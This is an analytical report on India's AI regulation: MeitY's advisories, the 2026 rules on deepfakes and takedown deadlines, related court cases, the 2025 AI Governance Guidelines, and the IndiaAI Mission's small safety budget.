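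The threat of losing safe harbour, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, gives the ministry strong leverage over social media companies. It has less leverage over chatbots, which may not have this protection. Gemini's answer about Modi, for example, came from Google's own system, not from a user.

The ministry's best argument for the March 2024 advisory was that the IT Rules already required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep unlawful content off their services. A company that released a model it knew to be unreliable was arguably not making such efforts, and the ministry was entitled to say how it understood the duty. This argument supports a warning to companies, and perhaps the labelling clause. It gives much less support to the permission clause, because nothing in the IT Rules let the ministry license software. SFLC.in, a digital rights group in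 Delhi, objects more broadly that advisories lack statutory force and so are not "law" under Article 19(2), which allows restrictions on speech only by law. The ministry withdrew the permission requirement before any court had to decide whether it could impose one.

MeitY's rules on synthetic content have a firmer legal basis. The ministry made them under section 87 of the IT Act, as Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* explains. One of the powers it used lets the government set guidelines for intermediaries that want safe harbour.

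### The rules on synthetic content

MeitY published draft rules on 22 October 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026, to take effect ten days later. The rules regulate "synthetically generated information", which includes deepfakes, cloned voices and realistic AI images.

The draft definition covered any information that a computer had artificially created or altered so that it reasonably appeared authentic. The final definition is narrower. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a government guide, it covers audio, visual or audio-visual material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to take for the real thing. Freshfields' *India Targets Deepfakes and AI Generated Content* notes that this excludes written text. According to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies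 the IT Amendment Rules 2026*, the definition doesn't depend on AI, so a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software can qualify.

The rules exclude routine editing, translation and accessibility work, as long as the result does not misrepresent the original. According to India TV's *Good Faith AI Use Exempt as India Tightens Synthetic Content Rules* (2026), MeitY confirmed in an FAQ published with the rules that AI-assisted educational material and technical touch-ups generally need no label.

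A service that lets people make or share synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures, such as automated filters, to block certain kinds. LawWeb's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026) takes its list of prohibited content from the official gazette. The list includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images published without consent, obscene content, false documents and content relating to explosives or weapons. The category most relevant to politics is material that misrepresents a person's identity, voice, actions or statements, or shows an event that never happened, in a way likely to deceive.

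**Labels and metadata.** Permitted synthetic content must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. The October draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the image, or a tenth of an audio clip's running time. The final rules replaced this size requirement with the more flexible word "prominent" (Singh 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). Where technically feasible, the service must also embed permanent metadata and a unique identifier for the tool that made the content, and it must not let users remove them. Someone can still make a copy without the metadata by filming a screen with a phone. A person who runs a freely downloaded model on a home computer may not be using an intermediary, so the rules may not cover that use.

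Before publishing a post, platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools. If the answer or the check shows that it is, the platform must add the label.

MeitY cut the time platforms have to obey a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three, for all unlawful content and not only deepfakes. Platforms must now act on complaints about nudity or impersonation within two hours instead of 24, and on most other requests to remove prohibited content within 36 hours instead of 72. The limit for general complaints fell from 15 days to seven. The three-hour limit was not in the October draft, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation, a Delhi digital rights group whose statement NewsClick (2026) published. The public therefore had no chance to comment on what became the most disputed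 part of the rules.

A platform that knowingly permits or promotes prohibited content, or fails to act on it, is treated as having neglected its due diligence and can lose safe harbour. Users risk account suspension and prosecution under other laws. The rules do not impose fines. SCC Online (2026) notes that platforms must explain the rules to users at least every three months. Services that generate synthetic content must also warn users that misuse may break criminal law, including election law.

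MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two references in the February text on 26 February. Both had cited India's code of criminal procedure where the penal code was also needed. Draft rule 3(4), the March 2026 proposal on binding advisories, would let the ministry add detail to the duties on synthetic content without amending the rules each time.

### A fake video of a candidate

Suppose that three days before a state election, someone uses an online video generator to fake a clip of a candidate admitting to taking a bribe, then uploads it to a large platform at 9 a.m.

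If the generator counts as an intermediary, the company behind it should have stopped him first, because the clip falsifies a person's statements in a way likely to deceive. If the company's filter fails, the clip should at least carry a label and metadata.

Before publishing a clip, the platform must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic and check the answer with technical tools. The uploader may lie, and the tools may fail to detect it. Labelling a deceptive fake would not make it acceptable, since the rules ban such fakes outright.

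If a candidate's agent complains to a platform at 10 a.m. that a clip impersonates the candidate, the platform has until noon to remove it. If an authorised police officer sends a notice about the clip at 10.30 a.m., the platform has until 1.30 p.m. to comply. But if a voter reports the same clip as misinformation at 10 a.m., the platform has until 10 p.m. the next day to act.

| What happens | Who must act | Time limit |
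|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to make the fake | The generator's provider, if it is an intermediary | Before the user can make or share it |
| Someone uploads it | The uploader declares it; the platform checks | Before publication |
| The candidate or her agent complains of impersonation | The platform | 2 hours |
| A court or authorised official orders removal | The platform | 3 hours |
| A voter asks the platform to remove it | The platform | 36 hours |

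After removing the clip, the platform may suspend the uploader's account but must preserve the evidence for investigators. Where the law requires it, the platform must also reveal the uploader's identity to the authorities or the candidate. A prosecution would follow the normal criminal process and would almost certainly end long after the election.

The platform would have the same two hours to decide if the clip were genuine and the candidate falsely called it a deepfake. It would risk its legal immunity by leaving up a fake, but the rules set no comparable penalty for removing a real recording. Obviously absurd satire falls outside the definition, and a realistic parody with a clear label may be lawful because it is unlikely to deceive, but a platform with two hours to decide may not trust its own judgement about whether a clip would deceive people.

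### Objections and the government's answers

The Internet Freedom Foundation says the three-hour limit turns platforms into "rapid fire censors". Singh, writing in The Pioneer, argues that platforms with so little time will rely on automated systems, which may remove parody or political commentary. The rules also protect platforms that remove too much because, as LawWeb explains, taking down content in compliance with the rules does not count against their safe harbour.

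Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told Parliament in August 2026 that the government was aware of the threat from deepfakes and had strengthened the rules in response, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The case for speed is very strong when a woman reports a fake nude image of herself, since each hour of delay means more copies and few people would defend the image as speech, but it is weaker when a police officer orders the removal of a political post. The two-hour limit is mainly for cases like the fake nude image, while the three-hour limit covers both kinds.

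Much of the criticism concerns who sends the notices. Agencies use the home ministry's online portal, Sahyog, to send platforms notices under section 79(3)(b). Human Rights Watch quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation's warning that this route could become "the primary censorship tool" because it is faster than section 69A and involves no hearing or independent review. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh 2026), published in The News Minute, reported that platforms were increasingly restricting posts by journalists, activists and political parties after such notices, often with little explanation to the user.

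The government had already tightened the process. Since 15 November 2025, only senior officials can issue these notices, and they must give reasons, according to Digital India. The rank requirement has had some effect in court. In August 2026 a police superintendent in Haryana had Facebook block a local news company's page, saying that one of the company's directors was using it to intimidate an extortion victim. The Punjab and Haryana High Court set the order aside on 5 October, Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports. The rules required an officer ranked deputy inspector general or higher, and the court called the superintendent's conduct "sheer highhandedness". It also held that users must receive a copy of any notice sent to the platform, although the rules don't say so. MeitY's advisory of December 2026 asked platforms to do much the same, but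 it doesn't cover blocking orders under section 69A, according to Hindustan Times.

Other courts have been more sympathetic to the government. In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court dismissed a challenge to Sahyog by X, formerly Twitter. The Gujarat High Court, hearing a public interest case about AI-generated videos, asked platforms how they were applying the existing law, according to SCC Online. It also told X to join Sahyog. In August 2026, X asked the court to modify that order, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In the Bombay High Court, the comedian Kunal Kamra is challenging both the portal and the amended rules. The court gave the government until 29 July to respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Seeks Centre's Reply on Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal* (2026).

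Two petitions filed in Delhi concern automated blocking. The legal news site LiveLaw wants Instagram to restore two short videos about Supreme Court proceedings and is contesting the duty to block content automatically. The court asked the other parties to respond on 19 November (LiveLaw, 2026). Six days later, an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, filed a petition against MeitY, the home ministry and Meta. Its central allegation is that Meta used the opposition leader's name and photographs as keywords for blocking posts (Jha, 2026, *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*).

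The court has not ruled on that claim. If it is true, a system meant to catch unlawful posts has also been catching lawful ones about a politician. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) links the automated mandate to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. Such an increase could result from censorship, a rise in unlawful content or badly tuned software, and each calls for a different remedy.

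Platforms can face the same threat for removing too much content. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the brief removal of a video posted by Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). A committee can't withdraw the protection, because courts decide whether it applies in a given case. But the warning shows that politicians use section 79 to pressure platforms even in a dispute that has little to do with unlawful content.

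A pending Supreme Court case may decide how far the government can go against misinformation. In 2023 MeitY amended the IT Rules to let an official fact-check unit identify "fake, false or misleading" statements about the government's business. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in 2024 because it restricted speech on grounds outside Article 19(2). Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023* reports that the Supreme Court refused to suspend that judgment while it considers the government's appeal, and sent the matter to three judges. The ban on deceptive deepfakes is easier to defend than the fact-check unit, because it concerns fabricated recordings and does not make the government the judge of claims about itself. But if the Court rules that falsehood alone cannot justify a restriction, MeitY would have to show that a deepfake also amounted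 to fraud, defamation or another recognised harm.

### What the ministry counted as unsafe

MeitY's advisories and rules treat AI systems as dangerous because of what they show or tell people. The government's guide to the 2026 rules lists content that misleads users, violates their privacy or threatens "national integrity". The government mainly seeks to protect voters, the wider public and people who appear in fake images. Most of the responsibility falls on platforms, which must filter, label and delete content.

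A system's capability hardly matters under the rules. They can cover a simple face-swapping program, but the labelling duty does not apply to a far more powerful model that produces only text. Filters must block realistic synthetic videos relating to explosives, but a chatbot's written instructions for making a bomb fall outside the definition, even though they might be more useful to an attacker. Other laws may still apply to the text. In August, Prasada included synthetic text among the threats he described to Parliament, but the rules he was defending would not require a label on Gemini's answer about Modi.

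The permission requirement of March 2024 came closest to a check on models before release. But MeitY didn't ask developers to test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and it was a model's answer on a political topic that led to the requirement. The elections clause similarly concerned AI's influence on voters, which even a fairly weak system can have if enough people believe its output.

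The pattern partly reflects the ministry's legal powers. The IT Act gives MeitY power over intermediaries and the content they carry but little over foreign laboratories, and deepfakes produce identifiable victims who complain. Officials who worried about advanced models could still have written rules about videos, so the lack of any mention of model capabilities in these texts is weak evidence that nobody in the ministry was concerned. The ministry's other work went somewhat further. Content authentication is one task among many in the 2025 Guidelines, and Vaishnaw's promise of a consultation paper in October 2026 concerned a possible law on AI itself.

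## What risks do the 2025 Guidelines recognise, and what do they ask for?

MeitY's advisories and platform rules mostly concern what people see online. The 2025 Guidelines, the national framework it released in November that year, also cover hiring software, medical scans, attacks on critical infrastructure and the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms. They have less force, because companies can ignore them without penalty. The Guidelines rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and careful software design to deal with most risks, and leave new legislation for later.

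### A framework that began with banks

In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India set up the committee whose seven sutras the national framework later adapted. The bank published the committee's findings on 13 August 2025, according to its press release *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). Four of the committee's eight members later joined the group that wrote the national framework, including Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired that group.

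The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 612 banks and other financial institutions conducted between February and May 2025. Only 127 (20.8 per cent) were using or developing AI. None of the smallest urban cooperative banks reported doing either, and the large banks mostly ran simple rule-based systems. Safeguards were weak even among the 127. Just 18 per cent kept audit logs, 14 per cent carried out regular audits, and 35 per cent checked for bias, but only during development. In a separate survey of 76 institutions, 85 per cent of respondents wanted a regulatory framework.

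The bank's committee complained that Indian finance had both too little AI and too little control over it, and these figures could support either complaint. Half of the committee's 26 recommendations aim to encourage innovation and half to reduce risk. It counted failure to adopt AI as a risk, partly because lenders may need the technology to counter criminals who use it. It also described dangers particular to finance, for example that many lenders relying on similar models may all cut credit at once in a crisis.

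MeitY's drafters kept the names of all seven sutras but changed what several of them require.

| Sutra | Reserve Bank committee | 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | Trust is non-negotiable where people's money is at stake | Without trust, AI's benefits will not reach people at scale |
| People First | Humans have final authority and can override AI | Humans have final control "as far as possible" |
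| Innovation over Restraint | Prefer responsible innovation, other things being equal | The same |
| Fairness and Equity | Outcomes must not discriminate; AI should widen access to finance | Outcomes must not discriminate, including against marginalised communities |
| Accountability | Whoever deploys AI is fully accountable, however autonomous the system | Responsibility depends on each party's function, the risk of harm and due diligence |
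| Understandable by Design | The institution using AI must understand its outcomes | Users and regulators should get clear explanations, where technically feasible |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Systems should be secure, resilient and energy-efficient | The same in substance, with a preference for smaller models |

The change to accountability matters most. A bank customer always knows which institution to blame, because a licensed bank stands between her and the software. In other sectors, a developer, a reseller and an employer may all have contributed to one decision, so the Guidelines reasonably divide responsibility. But someone who is harmed then has to find out which company did what, and she may not be able to.

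### From draft to final text

MeitY had published an earlier draft on 6 January 2025. A sub-committee of the Principal Scientific Adviser's advisory group wrote it, with Ravindran again as chair, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a briefing from a US–India business forum. The public originally had until 27 January to comment, but the consultation stayed open until 27 February, according to an IndiaAI notice. It drew more than 2,500 submissions, and in July MeitY appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text.

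According to the Centre for Internet and Society's submission to MeitY, the draft drew on principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It proposed a technical secretariat inside MeitY, a database of AI incidents and voluntary industry commitments on transparency. It also anticipated a Digital India Act, which MeitY had discussed as a replacement for the IT Act. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* describes another proposal, a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries.

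The final text replaced the OECD-inspired principles with the sutras and proposed amendments to the existing IT Act. It kept the incident database and the idea of a coordinating body, in a different form. It dropped the draft's recommendation of "baseline commitments" for highly capable or widely deployed systems, and none of the final recommendations sets separate commitments for them. Safeguards depend instead on the sector and the use. This works for a tool that reads X-rays, but it's harder to apply to a general-purpose model that doctors, lenders and fraudsters can all use.

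The *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not report how opinion divided among the submissions, so outsiders can't tell which changes the submissions caused. The influence of the committee's own members is easier to trace. The list of risks cites a 2024 paper that Amlan Mohanty co-wrote. The passage on incident reporting cites work by Ravindran and by Avinash Agarwal, a telecoms official. The passage on techno-legal regulation cites Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, and iSPIRT, a software think tank that Sharad Sharma co-founded. All five men sat on the committee. These references therefore offer little independent support for the committee's choices, though it is natural for a ministry to appoint people who have written on a subject.

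### Six categories of risk

The 2025 Guidelines sort the risks of AI into six categories. They seldom name the victims, so those listed in the right-hand column of the table are inferred from the examples.

| Category | Examples in the Guidelines | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Deepfakes; corrupted training data; inputs designed to fool AI in critical infrastructure | People in the fakes or deceived by them; users of the systems under attack |
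| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data that costs someone a job | Applicants and others subject to automated decisions |
| Transparency failures | Developing a system with personal data without consent | The people whose data it is |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of AI supply through market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change | Firms and public services that depend on AI |
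| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | The public |
| National security | Disinformation; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; lethal autonomous weapons | The state and the public |

Some of the categories are broader or narrower than their names suggest. The example of a transparency failure is a breach of privacy, since telling people how their data is used is not the same as getting their consent. "Systemic risks" are mostly threats to the supply of AI. If a foreign government stopped selling chips to India, that would count as a systemic risk even if every AI system in the country worked as intended. Because the Guidelines also mention regulatory change, a new law could count as a source of risk.

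None of the Guidelines' examples of risk describes harm by an Indian government department. The bias example concerns employment, although NITI Aayog had warned in 2021 that a faulty system could deprive people of welfare benefits. The Guidelines acknowledge elsewhere that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI purchases or manage the risks, and they recommend training. They barely consider that the state might misuse a system that works.

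The 2025 Guidelines give special attention to children and women. They argue that recommendation engines, the software that chooses what a user sees next, exploit children's developing brains by putting engagement ahead of well-being. This goes beyond the concern with unlawful content in MeitY's platform rules, because a feed of entirely lawful videos could still harm children in this way. The concern for women, who are harmed most by sexual deepfakes, is more familiar. The Guidelines offer few concrete remedies for either group. They suggest that India lead in building technical protections for children and ask that a future risk framework take account of vulnerable groups, but they don't propose any specific limit on recommendation engines.

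### "Innovation over Restraint"

The third sutra is that "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." Read strictly, it favours going ahead over waiting only when the likely benefits and harms of the two options are otherwise balanced, and only if the innovation is "responsible". Suppose a state health department can introduce an AI tool for tuberculosis screening now or wait six months for a trial. If officials have reason to think that the tool misses cases in women, the options are not equal, and the sutra doesn't favour introducing it now.

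Officials will rarely know enough to say whether other things are equal. When they don't, anyone who wants a delay must point to a likely harm, while the developer can rely on the sutra's default. The Guidelines add to this burden by asking for an Indian risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". Testing or experience abroad could supply some evidence about a new kind of system, but there would be no record of harm in India until after its release.

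The Reserve Bank's committee used the same sentence, but in a safer setting. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can inspect it, penalise it or order changes. Most other Indian users of AI have no such supervisor, so mistakes made in favour of innovation will be harder to correct.

### Existing law, and the case of prenatal scans

For most risks, the 2025 Guidelines favour using laws India already has. An annex matches harms to statutes. Impersonation with a deepfake comes under the criminal code and the IT Act, a false claim about an AI product under consumer law, and the use of personal data without consent under the data protection law.

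The annex lists four statutes that could apply to biased hiring software. They protect disabled people, transgender people, women, and Dalits and tribal communities. None covers religion, so they would not help a Muslim applicant whom a private employer's software had rejected because of his name. The list is only illustrative, but the gap matters because the Guidelines use hiring as their example of bias.

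The Guidelines describe one gap in more detail. India bans the use of prenatal tests to find out or reveal the sex of a foetus for non-medical reasons, because some families abort girls. The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act enforces this ban largely through clinics, which must register and keep records of their scans. The Guidelines warn that people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to determine the sex, and ask the government to review the Act.

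The Guidelines do not explain how the Act might fail, but it could plausibly happen as follows. A registered clinic performs a lawful scan to check a foetus's growth, and the doctor says nothing about its sex. The family photographs the image and uploads it to an AI service abroad, which tells them the sex. The family has probably broken the law, since the ban is broad, but the clinic has done nothing wrong, its records are in order, and inspectors have no machine to seize. Parliament could extend the Act's controls to software suppliers or require medical AI products to refuse such requests, but neither step would stop someone from running a freely downloaded model at home.

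The example also counts against the drafters' general reluctance to use licensing. India registers ultrasound clinics because prosecution after an abortion comes too late to prevent the harm. Controlling an activity in advance makes sense where the harm is serious, irreversible and hard to detect afterwards, and some other uses of AI could cause such harm.

### Voluntary measures, with a possible deadline

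The 2025 Guidelines ask companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily where the law does not already require them. A company might follow a technical standard, sign an industry pledge, publish the results of its safety tests or pay for an audit. The government would encourage this with public certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. Low-risk products might need only a transparency report and a way for users to complain, while products used in health or finance "may" need more.

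The Reserve Bank's committee had proposed an AI sandbox that gave firms data and computing power but no relief from any rule. The 2025 Guidelines would give sandbox participants "reasonable legal immunities", provided they published what they had tested, what protections they had used and what risks they had seen. These disclosures could provide valuable evidence, but the Guidelines don't say who would compensate a member of the public harmed during a trial.

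The 2025 Guidelines treat voluntary measures as a first stage. As the industry matures, sectoral regulators could turn some of them into mandatory minimum requirements, drawing on companies' experience. The Guidelines suggest that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months. They do not say how many firms would have to ignore a voluntary measure, or how much harm would have to occur, before it became compulsory. Without such a trigger, companies have little reason to expect consequences for ignoring a measure.

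### Who pays when AI goes wrong?

The 2025 Guidelines favour "graded" liability, in which a company's responsibility depends on its role, the risk it could have foreseen and the care it took. They call for the IT Act to be amended first, because its categories, such as "intermediary" and "publisher", predate modern AI, and it is unclear how they apply to a developer or a business that deploys someone else's model.

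The Guidelines also refer to the Reserve Bank committee's "tolerant" approach to one-off failures. Under the committee's proposal, set out in full by the Reserve Bank of India, this tolerance applied only to the supervisor's response. A bank that had reported incidents, commissioned audits and tested its system against attack could correct a first failure without facing full supervisory action. It would lose that leniency if it was grossly negligent, broke the rules repeatedly or failed to fix a known problem. The bank would still have to compensate customers for their losses, whether or not it had been careful. For example, it would have to compensate a shopkeeper if its fraud detector wrongly blocked her payments and she lost money as a result.

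The 2025 Guidelines mention the tolerance but leave out the guarantee of compensation. They call the rule of law "paramount" and say enforcement should focus on preventing harm, but they make no promise to a job applicant or a tenant like the one the committee made to the shopkeeper. If regulators in other sectors copied only the tolerance, the public, rather than companies, would bear some of the losses from experiments.

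### Learning from incidents

A national database of AI incidents would supply the evidence that the rest of the framework needs. Companies, public bodies and individuals would report harms to local databases run by regulators or other authorised bodies. The local databases would use a common format so that a national system could search them all. Analysts would look for patterns, and policymakers would adjust the risk framework in response. The national database would also hold classified intelligence on cyberattacks and disinformation, so the public could presumably see only part of it.

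Reporting to the database would be confidential and carry no threat of penalties. A company that expects a fine for reporting a fault has good reason to hide it. The approach resembles NITI Aayog's 2018 argument from aviation, where investigators learned from each crash. The Guidelines keep the database separate from the complaints systems they ask companies to run, so that people seeking a remedy do not have to rely on a research tool.

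The Centre for Internet and Society raised two objections to the January draft's version of the incident database. It said that a database records harm that has already happened, so it cannot replace an assessment before release, and that a public body that buys a system may not understand it well enough to recognise a fault. The final text answers part of the second objection by also inviting reports from individuals and private organisations. But many firms will have nothing to report because they are not looking for failures. Only about a quarter of respondents to the Reserve Bank's survey had a formal process for dealing with AI failures, even though lenders are among the most closely supervised companies in India.

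### Building the law into software

The Guidelines' main example of the techno-legal approach, in which software enforces a legal requirement, is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). DEPA is an Indian system for sharing data with permission that began in finance. When a borrower applies for a loan, the lender asks for particular records for a stated purpose. If she agrees, the system creates a consent token, a digital record of her permission. Her bank then releases only the data the token covers, so no one has to trust the lender to take only what it needs.

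"DEPA for AI Training" would adapt this to the development of models. If a company wanted to train a diagnostic tool on hospital records, the system would check that the company had permission to use each record, apply techniques that protect patients' privacy during training and keep an audit trail. This would give regulators something they could verify, unlike a promise in a privacy policy.

The 2025 Guidelines acknowledge that DEPA has limits. Techniques that protect privacy can make a model perform worse on some tests, and DEPA has little influence over what a model does after training. If most of the hospital's records came from men, the tool might miss disease in women even though every patient had consented. The Guidelines therefore say that DEPA also needs bias audits, transparency rules and sector-specific regulation. A patient who withdraws consent can stop future sharing but cannot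 easily remove what a model has already learned from her records. Engineers are still working on "machine unlearning" to solve this.

Software can check whether a token exists or a label is present, but it struggles to judge whether a decision was fair or a use of data proportionate, since people disagree about what those words require. The Centre for Internet and Society also warned that such systems can exclude people, citing a blockchain land-records programme in Andhra Pradesh that had weakened local institutions and shut out marginalised residents. A landowner whose name is missing from an official database may find it harder to get a claim accepted through an automated system than through a clerk.

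### "Real and present harm"

The last part of the 2025 Guidelines advises regulators to prioritise risks that involve "real and present harm" or that threaten people's lives, livelihoods or well-being. It also tells them to avoid heavy compliance requirements, such as licences and mandatory approvals, "unless deemed necessary". This advice is a clear change from March 2024, when MeitY itself demanded government permission for unreliable models.

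The advice covers threats as well as actual harm, so a regulator that identifies a danger to life doesn't have to wait for a death. Threats to livelihood or well-being also count. The advice does not exclude future dangers, but it will tend to give lower priority to those that are uncertain, slow or hard to see. One example is India's growing dependence on a few suppliers, which may hurt nobody until the supply stops. Another is harm from autonomous AI systems that coordinate with each other. The Guidelines mention that possibility and recommend research into future scenarios, but a regulator with a small staff would find it hard to justify putting such work ahead of current complaints.

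Bias could also rank low, even though it is common and happening now. A woman rejected by a hiring system may never discover that software made the decision, let alone that it treated her differently from a man, in which case she won't complain or appear in the incident database. Women who appear in sexual deepfakes usually find out and can identify the image. A ranking based on recorded harm will therefore place deepfakes above discrimination unless regulators look for discrimination themselves, for example by testing hiring systems with matched applications.

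The Guidelines adopt this order for practical reasons. Indian regulators have limited capacity, as the Guidelines acknowledge, and a licensing system they could not run properly would delay useful products without making them safer. Deepfake fraud and cyberattacks already harm people. The approach is weak on dangers that regulators could reduce only before release, because the Guidelines do not say what would make a licence "necessary".

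### The government's claim to Parliament

The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the upper house on 19 December 2025 that the framework did "not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". He said in the same answer that the framework relies on existing law and introduces no new statutory mechanisms, such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

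The claim is defensible only in the weak sense that the framework does not exempt risky systems from the laws that already apply to them. The framework is non-binding, so it cannot forbid anything, and it does not define a high-risk system. Its action plan includes developing an Indian method of classifying risk. It recommends that the government "mandate" complaints systems and "require" human oversight in sensitive sectors, but these recommendations are not binding unless an authority with the power to impose them does so.

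In practice, oversight depends on the sector. The Reserve Bank's digital lending rules require a bank that approves loans with AI to be able to audit how it judges borrowers, whereas a company needs no approval to screen job applicants with AI. The framework's illustrative table of responsible institutions lists regulators for banking, securities, insurance and telecoms, but not the labour ministry or any employment regulator. A rejected applicant might have a claim under one of the statutes in the annex, but only if she could prove what the software had done.

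The data protection law Prasada cited was little help either, because most of its duties were not due to apply until May 2027. A more accurate answer would have been that existing laws restrict some high-risk uses and the Guidelines ask companies to be careful with the others.

### Critics and defenders

Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", as quoted in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (Sinha, 2025). At the launch he also said the government wanted to use existing legislation wherever possible. Sood summed up the spirit of the framework as "Do No Harm", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

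Defenders can argue that many of the harms are not new. In its comments on the January draft, the Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) pointed out that machine learning had been in use for 30 years and that many concerns about AI apply to digital technology generally. Fraud with a cloned voice is already illegal, and a separate AI law could duplicate or contradict existing offences. Sectoral regulators also know more about loans or medicines than a new AI regulator would. This reasoning is strong for crimes that AI makes easier to commit, but weaker for cases like the prenatal scan, where the existing law depends on a clinic or an official that the technology bypasses.

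Business advisers mostly wanted the government to move faster. The consultancy EY's *AI governance guidelines* calls the speed of work on sandboxes and copyright the key to success. The Guidelines had suggested that copyright law might need to change so that developers could train models on protected works, with safeguards for the owners. EY describes the framework as a bet on innovation, but it advises companies that would benefit.

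Digital rights groups thought the whole model was too weak. In its response to the draft, the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF, 2025) called self-regulation and broad principles a helpful start but not enough to guarantee people's rights. An article in The Wire, published after the final version, noted that its writers had asked for an enforceable, rights-based framework, but both versions relied on voluntary and technical measures. The Centre for Internet and Society had wanted to limit the share of industry representatives in the proposed secretariat, to reduce the risk of companies capturing their own regulator. The final drafting committee included a technology lawyer, a Microsoft researcher who also advised IndiaAI, and the co-founder of a software think tank, but nobody from a digital rights group.

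Sinha is harsher, calling the document "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. He says that the government has singled out only deepfakes for regulation because they are politically sensitive, while avoiding facial recognition in public services. His criticism on liability is fair, because the drafters list factors to consider but give no rule that a court could apply. He goes too far in suggesting that deepfakes are the only subject the document treats in any detail. Its passages on prenatal scans, copyright and DEPA all identify specific problems, though they leave the solutions to others.

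The 2025 Guidelines do not rule out an AI law. Their action plan lists new laws for emerging risks as a long-term task, though the government was preparing to consult on an AI law within a year.

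## What does the IndiaAI Mission pay for under the name of safety?

The 2025 Guidelines call for tests, standards, an incident database and better-trained officials, all of which cost money. MeitY's main AI budget is the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees to spend over five years (about 1.25 billion dollars at the time; a crore is ten million). Safe and Trusted AI, one of the Mission's seven pillars, gets 20.46 crore, or about 2.5 million dollars.

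### A fifth of one per cent

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave Parliament the full breakdown in December 2024, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

| Pillar | What it pays for | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to graphics processors | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Large models built in India | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
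| Startup Financing | Capital for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for farming, health and other public needs | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public data in a form that developers can use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and governance frameworks | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration and unforeseen costs | 102.69 | 1.0% |

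The IndiaAI Mission allocates 223 times as much to compute as to safety. Even its allowance for overheads and contingency is five times larger than its safety budget. But the government gave safety much more prominence in its announcement of the Mission than in the budget. PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists four highlights under its headline, and one is Indian-made tools for "Safe, Trusted and Ethical AI".

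These figures are allocations, and the Mission has spent far less than it planned. The table below uses figures from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a report on MeitY's budget by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. India's financial year begins in April.

| Financial year | Original budget (crore rupees) | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
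| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet set in March 2026 | Not yet known |

In 2024–25 the whole Mission spent less than the safety pillar's five-year allocation. By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its term, the Mission had spent about 276 crore, under 3 per cent of its total budget. MeitY told the committee that the early work was setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that the pace had recently picked up. It asked for 2,000 crore for 2026–27 and received half that amount.

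The low spending seems odd given the Mission's 38,000 graphics processors, almost four times its original target. Spending is probably low because private cloud companies own most of these chips. The Mission signs up the companies and subsidises the people who rent the chips, so the number of processors can rise long before the Mission has to pay. The government plans to add another 20,000, according to *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), a study for the research organisation PRS Legislative Research.

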